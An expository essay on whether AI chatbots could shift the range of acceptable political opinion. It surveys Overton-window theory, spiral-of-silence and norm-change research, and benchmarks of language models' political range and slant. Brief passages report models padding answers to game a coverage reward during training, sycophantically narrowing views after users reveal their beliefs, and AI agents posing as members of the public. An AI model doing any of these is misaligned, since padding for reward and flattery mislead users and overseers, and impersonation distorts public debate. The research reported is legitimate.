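# How AI chatbots could change the range of acceptable political opinion and affect democratic deliberation

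## The Overton window, public deliberation and where chatbots come in

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer political questions, draft political messages and explain the news. Some researchers think this could shift the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public life without others treating them as unacceptable. A related worry is the effect on deliberation, in which citizens exchange reasons about a common decision, hear opposing views and stay open to changing their minds. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025) raise both worries in *The Ethics Engine*, writing that political discourse increasingly passes through AI mediators and that nobody knows how these systems "shift Overton windows, amplify extremism, or destabilize democratic deliberation". An AI mediator here is a system that stands between a person and political information, or between one person's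 words and another's reading of them.

They raised the question but did not test it. Their software gives psychological questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots, so it measures what the models express, not how the models affect the people who talk to them. Testing the question on people requires first deciding what counts as a shift in the "Overton window", a term writers have used to mean several different things.

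### Overton's idea

Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. In the mid-1990s, according to the Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to explain to potential donors how an organisation that neither fights elections nor votes on laws could still affect policy. He proposed lining up the policy options on any issue by how much government interference they involve. Only a group of neighbouring policies on that line is politically possible at a given moment, and a think tank can try to move the group. His colleague Joseph Lehman (2009) recalled that Overton drew the line vertically, with "more free" at the top, so that nobody would confuse it with left and right. Overton died in a plane crash in 2003. Lehman, who later became the Center's president, built a presentation around the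 idea, and he and his colleagues gave it Overton's name.

*The Overton Window* (Lehman, 2010) gives the most exact definition of the idea: a policy is politically acceptable if officeholders believe they can support it and survive the next election. On this account, politicians rarely move the window. Society changes first, then politics, then policy. The Mackinac Center gives the example of Prohibition, which was once federal law in the United States but which virtually no politician would propose today.

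Overton's favourite example was Michigan's schools. Nathan Russell (2006), in the Center's earliest article on the subject for general readers, writes that in the 1980s a Michigan politician could suggest small changes to the rules on home schooling but could not seriously contemplate charter schools, which are publicly funded and independently run. Later, politicians could campaign for charter schools without losing, and it had become unwise to propose new restrictions on home schooling, so both edges of the window had moved in the same direction. Russell offers no polling, and the Center had taken a side in the debate, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence.

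In 2006 the commentator Joshua Treviño added a scale of six degrees to the Overton window: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and policy. The window includes everything from "acceptable" onwards. The scale combines two different measures. Its lower degrees describe whether people can say something at all, while "popular" describes how many people agree, and an idea can have many supporters but still be hard to say aloud.

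The term is also now used well beyond elections, and the Center has found it in *GQ*, applied to men's footwear. Most people who use it now mean the range of opinions that anyone can acceptably express, which differs from the range a candidate can express without ruining their chances of election. Calling for the abolition of all public schooling would end most political careers, but a student can defend the idea over dinner without being shunned. The broader meaning is the relevant one for chatbots, because most of their users will never run for office.

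### Hallin's spheres and the opinion corridor

The press scholar Daniel Hallin drew a similar picture in *The Uncensored War*, his 1986 book on news coverage of the Vietnam War. The press critic Jay Rosen, in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009), describes it as a doughnut. The hole is the sphere of consensus, where journalists feel no need to present opposing views. The ring is the sphere of legitimate debate, where they try to be balanced. Views outside the ring fall in the sphere of deviance, and journalists either leave them out or present them as unacceptable.

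Rosen complained that journalists sort views into these spheres without noticing, so there is nobody to argue with about the sorting. He thought the press could do this only while members of its audience could not talk to each other, and that the internet was ending that. In a reply, Hallin doubted that opinion online was any closer to what the public really thinks. He also cited Tocqueville's remark that in America public opinion is often a greater barrier to free thought than control from above.

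Hallin's model, unlike Overton's, has a centre that is closed to debate. People can fall outside acceptable opinion by questioning a supposed consensus as well as by holding an extreme view. The parallel with chatbots is fairly direct, since a chatbot's reply to a political question also gives one view, gives several or declines to engage, and it does so for everyone who asks.

A third metaphor comes from Sweden, where the political scientist Henrik Ekengren Oscarsson wrote in a December 2013 blog post that debate had become a narrowing "corridor of opinion" (*åsiktskorridor*). His evidence was that about 40% of Swedes in surveys wanted the country to accept fewer refugees and 20% favoured the death penalty for murder, but people rarely expressed either view in public. Koivunen's *Managing moods* describes how critics of Swedish refugee policy took up the phrase and the tabloid *Expressen*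 promised to print more "counter-voices", while others denied that any corridor existed. One columnist called the term a device of the far right.

The sceptics have a point about the evidence. People may rarely voice a common view in public because they fear the reaction or because they don't find the topic pressing. Oscarsson's list also included the quarter of Swedes who wanted more wolves, and it isn't obvious that they were afraid to say so. A later survey asked about fear directly. Uppsala University's *Political intolerance limits debate in Sweden* (2022) reports that in autumn 2021 more than half of respondents agreed that they could not express their views openly because others might take offence. The survey had a representative sample of 3,500 people and an overall response rate of 48%. However, a single survey can't show whether the corridor had narrowed since 2013.

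### A working definition

Take one issue and one group of people. For each position *p*, let *a*(*p*) be its acceptability, measured as the share of the group who think a person may voice *p* in public, whether or not they agree with it. The Overton window *W* is then the set of positions whose acceptability reaches some threshold *t*:

*W* = { *p* : *a*(*p*) ≥ *t* }

The table applies this to five positions on refugees, with a threshold of 50%. The percentages are invented.

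| Position | Start | Shift | Widening | Narrowing | Split: group 1 | Split: group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit none | 30 | 55 | 55 | 10 | 55 | 5 |
| Admit fewer | 65 | 80 | 75 | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| Keep the present number | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Admit more | 65 | 40 | 75 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Admit everyone who applies | 30 | 10 | 55 | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| Window | fewer to more | none to present | all five | present only | none to present | present to everyone |

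A shift moves the window without changing its width, so "admit none" comes in and "admit more" drops out. Widening adds the positions at both ends without removing any, and narrowing leaves only the status quo. In a split, if the two groups are the same size, their average is exactly the starting column. A national poll would then show no change, even though there is now only one position that members of both groups can voice without trouble.

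The threshold is convenient but can mislead. A position whose acceptability rises from 30% to 49% remains outside the window, while a much smaller rise, from 49% to 51%, moves a position inside it. Anyone measuring the window should also report the acceptability figures.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, similarly distinguishes position from width. It cites work by Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, who mapped the views that models will state or refuse to state and found that the width of that range is a separate property from a model's average political leaning. A model's range is also distinct from a society's, since a chatbot could refuse to argue for a position that its users continue to voice.

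One can also define the window by what happens to people who step outside it. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (Klingborg, Mavor and Stewart, 2026) does this in a computer simulation of online discussion that uses two windows at once. The "hard" window is the range of views a platform treats as acceptable, and the simulation penalises people for posting outside it. The "soft" window depends on the views each simulated person has recently met, and the simulation also penalises straying far from those. In runs with 100 simulated people, a small hard window tended to produce runaway polarisation, a medium one consensus, and a wide one two camps that stayed within the limits. Real people may not behave like this, but the soft window is a useful idea because a chatbot could change the mix of views a person has recently met without any change to platform rules.

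### Opinion, perceived norm and willingness to speak

Acceptability is easy to confuse with private opinion, perceived norms and willingness to speak. Suppose a Swede wants her country to take fewer refugees, which is her private opinion. Her perceived norm is her belief about how many other Swedes agree with her or would approve, and it may be badly wrong. Her willingness to say what she thinks to colleagues or strangers depends on that perceived norm, and also on her job, her temperament and who else is in the room.

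Researchers can measure opinion by asking "Should Sweden accept fewer refugees?", the perceived norm by asking "What share of Swedes would say yes?", and willingness to speak by asking "Would you say so at work?" To measure acceptability, they need a fourth question: "Is it all right for someone to say this in public, even if you disagree?" The 2021 Swedish survey came close to asking this. Respondents named a group they disliked, and Uppsala University reports that one in five thought members of that group should not be allowed to express their views. But that item is about a group's rights, so it only partly reveals which positions people consider unacceptable to express.

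Most studies of chatbots and politics measure only opinion. Suppose a chatbot persuades a thousand people who wanted to admit more immigrants that the country should admit fewer. Their private opinions have changed, but the acceptability of both positions may not have. People may also come to think a view is acceptable to express without liking it any better. Changes in opinion may affect acceptability once people start to speak up, and experiments on how norms change are relevant to when that happens, but a persuasion result alone doesn't establish it.

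### What deliberation requires

In deliberative democracy, according to *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons that free and equal people should accept, both to reach a decision they can justify and to show mutual respect. Green, Kingzette and Neblo point out in *Deliberative Democracy and Political Decision-Making* that everyday political conversation often falls short of this, though it does tend to go along with greater political participation. A world with chatbots should therefore be compared with ordinary, patchy political talk, not the theorists' ideal. Against that baseline, "destabilise" would mean that people hear fewer opposing views, that the sides no longer share basic facts, that people fall silent, or that the losers stop accepting results as legitimate. Researchers could observe each of these changes. Politicians fall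 silent as well as voters, for instance. In the study behind Uppsala University's *Fear silences women politicians in public debate* (2026), 38% chose not to speak out publicly on some issue for what one of the researchers called undemocratic reasons.

These signs need not appear together, and a moving window is not one of them. Americans were once lenient about drunk driving. After decades of campaigning by Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded in 1980, a politician who proposed weaker laws would be very unpopular. The window moved a long way through open argument. Deliberation can also get worse without the window moving, if people stop meeting anyone who disagrees with them.

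### Where chatbots come in

A chatbot can act as a mediator in four roles:

- It answers questions, for example about what a party's tax plan would do or whether a slogan is offensive.
- It drafts and edits what people write, from a comment under a news story to a letter to a member of parliament.
- It explains other people's posts, by summarising a thread or saying what the writer probably meant.
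- It facilitates organised discussion by summarising views, rephrasing messages or drafting statements that the group might agree on.

A chatbot's effect on deliberation depends on its role. When it answers a question, it reaches one person and most directly affects that person's private opinion. When it edits someone's writing, it changes what everybody else reads, so it can alter their sense of what others think even if the writer's own view doesn't change. When it explains a post, it can make an opponent look more or less reasonable, and when it facilitates a discussion, it affects who gets heard.

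Researchers disagree about which democratic uses of AI to pursue. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) lists balanced information for voters, automated fact-checking and help in finding common ground among the possible benefits. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that AI scientists should help citizens navigate the informal public sphere rather than focus on formal deliberation, because citizens have reason to deliberate for themselves.

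In all four roles, much depends on choices the company makes beforehand. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot and users normally do not see. The company might use it to instruct the model to present several sides of a disputed issue, and can rewrite it without retraining the model. Post-training, which follows a language model's initial training on raw text, shapes how the model answers and what it declines to say. Developers often have people or other models rate sample answers and then train the model to give answers like those that score well, so the raters' idea of a reasonable political answer can influence every user's conversations.

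Instructions alone can have a large effect on a model's answers. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos describe a study, run with the Neuropolitics Lab at the University of Edinburgh, that gave authoritarianism questionnaires to GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok. Under neutral instructions, the models scored about half as high as typical people on right-wing authoritarianism. Adding a sentence that told a model it was an extremely conservative person in the US raised its scores to unrealistic levels. Training presumably contributed to the low neutral scores, but the researchers could not trace them to particular training decisions. Doing so would take controlled training experiments, which need either a company's cooperation or an open-source model.

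## How the limits of acceptable opinion move

Many Swedes told pollsters things about refugees that they rarely said in public. Researchers who study how such silences form and break mostly start from the perceived norm, or what people believe others find acceptable. People judge what they can safely say by observing others, and their own speech or silence then informs other people's judgments.

### The spiral of silence

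In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, in *The Spiral of Silence*, defined public opinion as "the opinion which can be voiced in public without fear of sanctions". That is close to the broad meaning of the Overton window. She assumed that most people fear isolation more than being wrong, so they keep track of which views are common and which are gaining ground. People who think their side is winning talk freely, while those who think their side is losing avoid the subject. This makes the winning side seem bigger than it is, which leads more people on the losing side to go quiet. This can happen without anyone changing their mind, although Noelle-Neumann expected that some people eventually would.

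To test the idea, she asked West Germans to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers were discussing a controversial topic, and to say whether they would join in. In August 1972 she compared two groups who both expected socialism to establish itself in West Germany. Among those who welcomed the prospect, 53% would have liked to discuss it, against 28% of those who saw it as a danger. The worried group was much larger (388 people to 229), but on these figures slightly more of the people willing to talk would have come from the smaller group.

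The exceptions included supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss and opponents of the treaties with Moscow and Warsaw. Both groups were clear minorities but were at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann concluded that a long struggle can leave a "hard core" of people who have got used to isolation and no longer care about it.

Answers about an imagined train journey are weak evidence of what people do, and later research suggests that the average effect is small. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people perceived for their views and how readily they expressed them, so perceived support accounts for about 1% of the variation in speaking up. The correlation was no weaker online than offline, and it rose to 0.34 when people talked to family,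 friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives.

The spiral of silence theory describes a process that builds on itself, which a single survey can't capture. In *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, Matthes used three waves of survey data on unemployment to compare changes in the perceived climate of opinion with changes in expression, and his findings supported the dynamic version of the theory.

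### Preference falsification

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) asked why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against him from exile, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive.

Kuran's answer was preference falsification, which means stating a preference in public that differs from the one you hold in private. In his model each person has a private preference *x* between 0 (keep the present order) and 1 (replace it), and publicly backs one side or the other, so *y* is either 0 or 1. They choose the *y* that gives them the most of

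*V* = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*)

*R* is the reputational benefit of being on that side, which grows with the number of people who publicly support it. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as *y* gets further from *x*. The formula has no term for the political outcome, because one person's voice makes almost no difference to it. Someone who hates the regime will therefore still publicly support it while the opposition looks tiny. They will switch once they expect enough others to do so, and the number they need is smaller the more they hate the regime.

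In one of Kuran's worked cases, nobody openly opposes the government at first, and opposition lasts only if people come to expect that more than 20% will join it. If they expect 15%, fewer than 15% speak out, and expectations fall back to zero. If they expect 25%, more than 25% speak out, which brings in still more people until everyone openly opposes the government. In another case, with less private discontent and weaker rewards for joining the opposition, no jump in expected opposition, however large, has a lasting effect. Growing discontent can't start the process by itself, since even people who fully support change may stay silent while they think they are alone.

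The theory explains surprises almost too easily, which is a weakness. Kuran's *Now out of Never* makes a similar argument about the Eastern European revolutions of 1989, but once a regime has fallen, everyone has a reason to say they always hated it. To distinguish falsification from a real change of opinion, a researcher needs a record of what people privately wanted at the time.

### One person in a hundred

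*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how much can depend on small differences. Its example is a riot, but the model applies equally well to speaking up. Suppose 100 people each have a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak before they will. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first speaks unprompted, which is enough for the second, and those two are enough for the third, and so on until all 100 are speaking.

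Now give the person with threshold 1 a threshold of 2. The first person speaks, nobody follows, and the total stays at one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, so an opinion poll would find two identical crowds. In general, if *F*(*r*) is the share of people whose threshold is at or below *r*, the share speaking at each step is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the process stops when *r* = *F*(*r*).

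Whether people reach their threshold depends on how many others they believe are speaking, even if that belief is false. Suppose that in the second crowd, where only one person is speaking, a rumour spreads that two are. Both people with threshold 2 now speak, which makes three real speakers, and the rest follow until all 100 have joined in. But if everyone except the first speaker had a threshold of 50, the same rumour would have no effect, and it would take 49 imaginary speakers to get them to speak. A small change in perceived support can therefore have a huge effect or none, and average opinion doesn't predict which.

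Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each simulated person a small chance of acting before their threshold was reached or failing to act afterwards. This removed most of the unpredictability, because someone who spoke early could bridge a gap like the one at threshold 1. It also allowed some groups with no natural first speaker to get started. Granovetter's model is thus so sensitive to small differences partly because it assumes that people are perfectly consistent. But Macy and Evtushenko agree with him that a group can remain stuck in a silence that most of its members would like to break.

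### Experiments on perceived support

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, tested whether news about other people's views changes what people will do in public. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. They told half of them that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016 and the other half that Hillary Clinton had won the county, both of which were true.

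They then offered each person a dollar to authorise a donation, which the participant would not have to pay for, to the Federation for American Immigration Reform. They described it as a group that wanted less immigration, and quoted its founder on the need for a "European-American majority". They promised half the participants anonymity. They told the others that their individual decisions would appear on a website for all the Pittsburgh participants, and hinted that their names might appear too.

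In a second experiment, 1,830 Democrats each divided $2 between themselves and one of the people who had donated. The table shows both results.

| News about who won locally | Donated in private | Donated in public | Democrats gave a private donor | Democrats gave a public donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 30% | 20% | $0.78 | $0.81 |
| Trump | 31% | 33% | $0.78 | $0.88 |

People who heard about Clinton's win were about a third less likely to donate in public than in private, but there was no such gap among those who heard about Trump's win. The two groups donated in private at practically the same rate, so the news seems to have changed people's willingness to donate publicly rather than their opinions. News of Trump's win also raised the average estimate of the share of Pittsburgh voters who agreed with the founder's statement, from 42.6% to 50.1%. The researchers asked for that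 estimate after the donation, so some donors may have inflated it to justify donating.

The experiment alone can't show whether Trump's win removed a stigma or Clinton's win created one. An earlier version, run online around the 2016 election, suggests that Trump's win removed one, because even before the vote, people who had received no news about his popularity were less willing to donate when someone could see them.

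The Democrats' behaviour is harder to interpret. Only 8% gave nothing to a public donor from a Trump area, compared with 18% to 22% in the other three conditions. Bursztyn and his co-authors think the Democrats suspected this donor of merely going along with the neighbours, rather than finding the donation more acceptable there. People may punish a remark less because they doubt that the speaker means it, even if they think it is just as bad.

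The same process can also make norms more liberal. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that the vast majority of young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but greatly underestimated how many similar men agreed. When the researchers told a random selection of them the true figure, these men became more willing to help their wives look for work. Months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. This is stronger evidence than a change in the men's survey answers because their wives acted differently.

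*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced this underestimate among both men and women. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family, so people can misjudge one norm without misjudging a closely related one.

### Radical-right parties in parliament

Secret ballots record the private preferences that are central to Kuran's theory. The political scientist Vicente Valentim (2021), in *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support*, compared official results with what voters told interviewers after the election. The surveys captured only about 80% of the radical right's vote, with no such shortfall for other kinds of party. He treated this gap as a measure of stigma.

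Many countries admit a party to parliament only if it wins a fixed share of the vote, often 4% or 5%. Parties just above and just below that threshold should be much alike, except that one group has seats. Valentim compared them across 58 elections in 21 countries and found that the share of radical-right voters who admitted their vote to an interviewer was 37 to 51 percentage points higher when the party had narrowly won seats. Centre-right parties showed no such jump, so the usual urge to claim a vote for a winner doesn't fully explain the difference. Its exact size is uncertain because the study had only 80 party results, and a party near a 4% threshold has only about 60 voters in a survey of 1,500.

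His other two studies found smaller effects in the same direction. When the UK Independence Party (UKIP) won its first seat at a general election in 2015, the share of its voters who admitted their choice rose by around 20 points relative to the main parties. In surveys that combined interviews with private questionnaires, sitting in parliament raised the ratings that radical-right parties received in interviews relative to those they received in private. People even rated these parties higher in interviews than in private, which Valentim tentatively attributes to euphoria.

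Valentim argued in a 2022 interview with Populism Observer, *Radical Right Between Stigma and Normalization*, that norms can change much faster than attitudes because norms depend on guesses about what others accept. In *The normalization of the radical right* (2024), he concludes that radical-right behaviour is increasing across Western democracies while the number of citizens with radical-right views is not. However, Bischof and Wagner (2019) found that a radical-right party's entry into parliament also polarises voters, so private opinions may start to change as well.

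It is also unclear what people learn from the party's success. Valentim found signs that the effect was stronger where the threshold for winning seats was low, and that voters became more willing to admit their choice as the weeks passed. If people were learning how many others had voted for the party, the effect should instead be strongest where the threshold is high, and it should appear at once. Valentim thinks people take the seats themselves as a sign that the party is now respectable. The seats are also public, so each voter knows that everyone else has seen them too.

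### Do extreme demands make moderate ones acceptable?

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg reported in 2022 that a protest movement's "radical flank", its more extreme wing, raised support for the movement's moderates when it used radical tactics such as property damage, but not when it had a radical agenda. Their experiments, on the animal rights and climate movements, are the closest experimental test of a popular piece of advice about the Overton window, which is to demand something outrageous so that a lesser demand sounds reasonable. The result doesn't support that advice, which is about voicing extreme positions.

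In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found mixed results in experiments that used invented newspaper reports. In a British experiment with 485 people, the reports were about a university cutting its sustainable catering, and the presence of a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In an American experiment with 455 people, the reports were about fracking, and the radical flank reduced support for the radicals instead.

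Extreme protest can also hurt the cause as a whole. In six earlier experiments by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, it made people identify less with movements ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Both findings can be true, since moderates may gain from the comparison with radicals even as fewer people identify with the movement. But all these studies measured support or identification rather than acceptability, so the popular claim remains largely untested.

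Overton's colleagues believed that politicians mostly follow the window, and Valentim's results partly support them. Radical-right parties could enter parliament only because enough voters already agreed with them. Once there, however, the parties made those voters more willing to admit their views, so politicians can widen the window for opinions that people already hold.

### What a chatbot would have to do

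An election changes perceived norms because everyone knows that the result reflects other people's votes. A chatbot's answer isn't a tally of opinions, so it would have a similar effect only if users took it as evidence of what others accept. That could happen when someone asks what most people think, or when a chatbot describes a position in passing as mainstream or fringe. A refusal might make a view seem less acceptable if the user concludes that most people find the topic offensive. Noelle-Neumann thought that people depend on the mass media for their sense of opinion beyond their own circle, and some may come to use chatbots in the same way. But a user who attributes the answer to one company's caution has little reason to change their mind about what other people accept.

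Chatbots could also change the opinions people see others express, even if readers don't trust the chatbot or know it was involved. If thousands of people let a chatbot soften their comments on immigration, readers could reasonably conclude that public opinion had softened. AI agents posing as members of the public could create a similar impression without any real commenters.

Another advantage of edited comments as a signal is that everyone can see them. A seat in parliament is equally visible, but a conversation with a chatbot is private, so the user can't tell whether a colleague who asked the same question got the same answer. Valentim cites earlier research in which public information changed behaviour more than private information did.

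Both routes also require people who are keeping their opinions to themselves. Where everyone already says what they think, a changed impression of other people's views can't bring hidden opinions into the open, though it could still frighten some people into silence. A study of chatbots would have to measure public behaviour to detect either change. In Pittsburgh, a researcher who had recorded only the private donations would have seen 30% and 31%, and concluded that the news had no effect.

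## Which political positions chatbots will state, and who decides

If people treat a chatbot as a guide to which opinions others accept, its influence will depend on which views it presents, which it leaves out and which it refuses to express. Researchers measure the range of views a chatbot expresses in two main ways. They can ask a model to argue for many positions and record which ones it refuses, or they can count how many of the public's views appear in an ordinary answer. The two methods can give very different results for the same model.

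### Mapping a model's limits

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, mapped the political limits of 27 language models using the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on two axes, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. Models often give evasive answers to direct questions about their politics, so the researchers asked for a short essay on each statement instead. They used another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to rate how far each essay agreed with the statement. When the researchers rated 248 essays themselves, their ratings matched the model's about 90% of the time.

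The researchers first had each model write essays on the statements without a role, which gave its default position. They then asked for the essays again in eight extreme roles, such as a left-wing authoritarian. A model that plays every role fully will reach the edges of the map, while one that refuses or hedges will stay closer to the middle or to its default. The researchers drew a window around each model's results and calculated how much of the map it covered. The table gives some of their figures, with negative numbers for left and libertarian positions.

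| Model | Default, economic | Default, social | Share of map |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3% |
| Llama 2 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 1.7% |
| Llama 4 | −6.4 | −4.7 | 50.6% |
| Qwen, small version | −0.8 | −1.5 | 12.2% |
| Qwen, larger version | −3.2 | −1.7 | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | −0.4 | −3.2 | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −5.1 | 67.5% |

By default, most models took libertarian-left positions. Most also would not, or could not, argue for authoritarian positions or for free markets combined with social liberty. Newer models tended to argue for a wider range of positions, but their defaults were also further left. For example, GPT-5 mini will argue for a slightly wider range than GPT-4o, but it is much more left-wing when not asked to play a role. Few users will ask for an essay from an authoritarian viewpoint, so a model's default probably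 has more effect than its range on which views they come to see as normal.

The figures reflect both whether a model will state a political position and how well it can do so. The larger Qwen model covers four times as much of the map as the small one. Both come from the same company, so the most likely reason is that the larger one is better at playing roles. The researchers ran the downloadable models on their own computers, so the tiny window for DeepSeek-R1 may not match what people see in DeepSeek's app.

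### Overton pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and co-authors, proposed a different standard, Overton pluralism, which an answer meets if it includes every reasonable view on the question. The paper distinguished this from steerable pluralism, where a model adopts whichever perspective the user requests, and distributional pluralism, where it expresses each view in proportion to the share of people who hold it. A chatbot that defended legal abortion in 60% of conversations and opposed it in 40% might match public opinion exactly, but a user would hear only one side in each conversation.

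Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the first idea into a score. For a model *M* and a question *x*, let *W*(*x*) be the set of reasonable views. Then

coverage(*M*, *x*) = (number of views in *W*(*x*) that *M*'s answer represents) ÷ (number of views in *W*(*x*))

and the model's score is its average coverage over all the questions. On gun control, for instance, the researchers found six views. Suppose an answer represents only the call for stricter laws, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed position that about 5% held. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by its popularity, and on that version the same answer gets about 0.66.

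The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans who resembled the country in age, gender, ethnicity and party to find out what the views were. Each took three of the 60 questions. They wrote their opinion, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as holding one view. An answer covered that view if the group rated it at least 4 on average.

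The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with an average of 0.39. An answer that covered just one view each time would have scored 0.17. Even taking the best of the eight answers for each view raised coverage to only 0.69. Only DeepSeek V3 beat the weighted score that a model would get by covering just the largest group on every question. The demanding cut-off may explain some of these low scores, because an answer that gives six views a sentence each could leave everyone feeling only partly represented.

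DeepSeek-R1 was also among the better models here, despite covering about 1% of the map in the essay test. The results needn't conflict, because a model can describe several opinions well enough to satisfy the people who hold them and still fail to argue for any extreme one.

The set *W*(*x*) reflects private opinion rather than acceptability. It would therefore include a common but taboo view and leave out one that everyone tolerates but nobody in the sample holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the score depends on who supplied the views and who judged them defensible, and suggests using separate sets for different groups.

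Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, tried to train small models to include a range of perspectives in each answer. A model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a program compared the perspectives in them with a reference list. Each answer could earn up to 1.5 points for covering the list, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for correct formatting, and training made higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When the researchers removed the reward for avoiding repetition, the answers kept getting longer, apparently because padding was an easy way to raise the coverage score.

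On the researchers' own test, Qwen3-8B scored 47.2 after training. The untrained version scored 27.3 when asked for several perspectives, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the same request. On an adapted form of the Poole-Dayan benchmark, with an AI judge in place of people, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.337 to 0.428, just behind GPT-5.4 at 0.441. So the method works, but its advantage over a larger model disappears on questions from outside the researchers' own test. Another limitation is that a language model generated the original perspectives in the reference lists and people reviewed them afterwards, so the trained models learn a range of opinion that another model first proposed.

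*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed their beliefs. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users.

### Why measures of slant disagree

Most research on chatbots' politics concerns slant, a systematic push towards one side. Researchers usually give a model a political questionnaire and force it to choose an answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had done this. When they were not forced to choose, all ten models tested in the paper often gave no usable answer, and some never gave one. In a sample of those replies, 63% presented arguments for both sides.

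Small changes in wording also affected the results. GPT-3.5 appeared more than twice as left-wing when asked to "state" its opinion as when asked how it "perceives" a statement. The two results were further apart than the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Röttger and his co-authors then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write texts, such as blog posts, that took a clear side. On about one in three statements, the models mostly agreed with the statement in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with it in the texts they wrote.

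Those models are now old, and newer ones may be steadier. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for comparing many models, citing evidence that different questionnaires show political leanings in the same direction. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing under 2%. That makes a questionnaire reasonable for ranking models, but it doesn't show that the answers predict what a model will say about a particular law.

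In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections. The models agreed most with the left-wing parties. He then gave nine leading models summaries from the official booklets for 48 real referendums and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote 98% of the time in the main test. The other eight were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to the Centre in the referendums.

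Memorized results could explain part of that change. The prompts included the title and date of each vote, and some votes were five years old, so the results may have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side 98% of the time. If centre parties usually back the winning side, a model that repeated memorized results would look centrist. Memorization can't explain the answers of Grok, which voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at almost the same rate. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change.

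For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot set-ups twice a day for 30 days to rate 40 presidential actions by their long-term effect on the United States, from −5 to +5. Barack Obama's actions averaged +2.65, Joe Biden's +2.04, and Donald Trump's −0.67 in his first term and −2.95 in his second. All five set-ups ranked the administrations in the same order, and any two of them disagreed about whether an action was good or bad about 4% of the time.

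This agreement shows that the judgments are stable, but not that they are fair. Three of the five set-ups were versions of Claude, Claude also helped choose the actions, and the study didn't include ChatGPT or Grok. Models trained on similar text could agree because they share a bias or because they are all right about the consequences. Vasilyev had no independent standard for determining which, and he doesn't claim to have one.

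Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers for slant, so the researchers did not have to set their own standard for slant. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed on the overall direction of the slant, and that OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's Gemini the most neutral.

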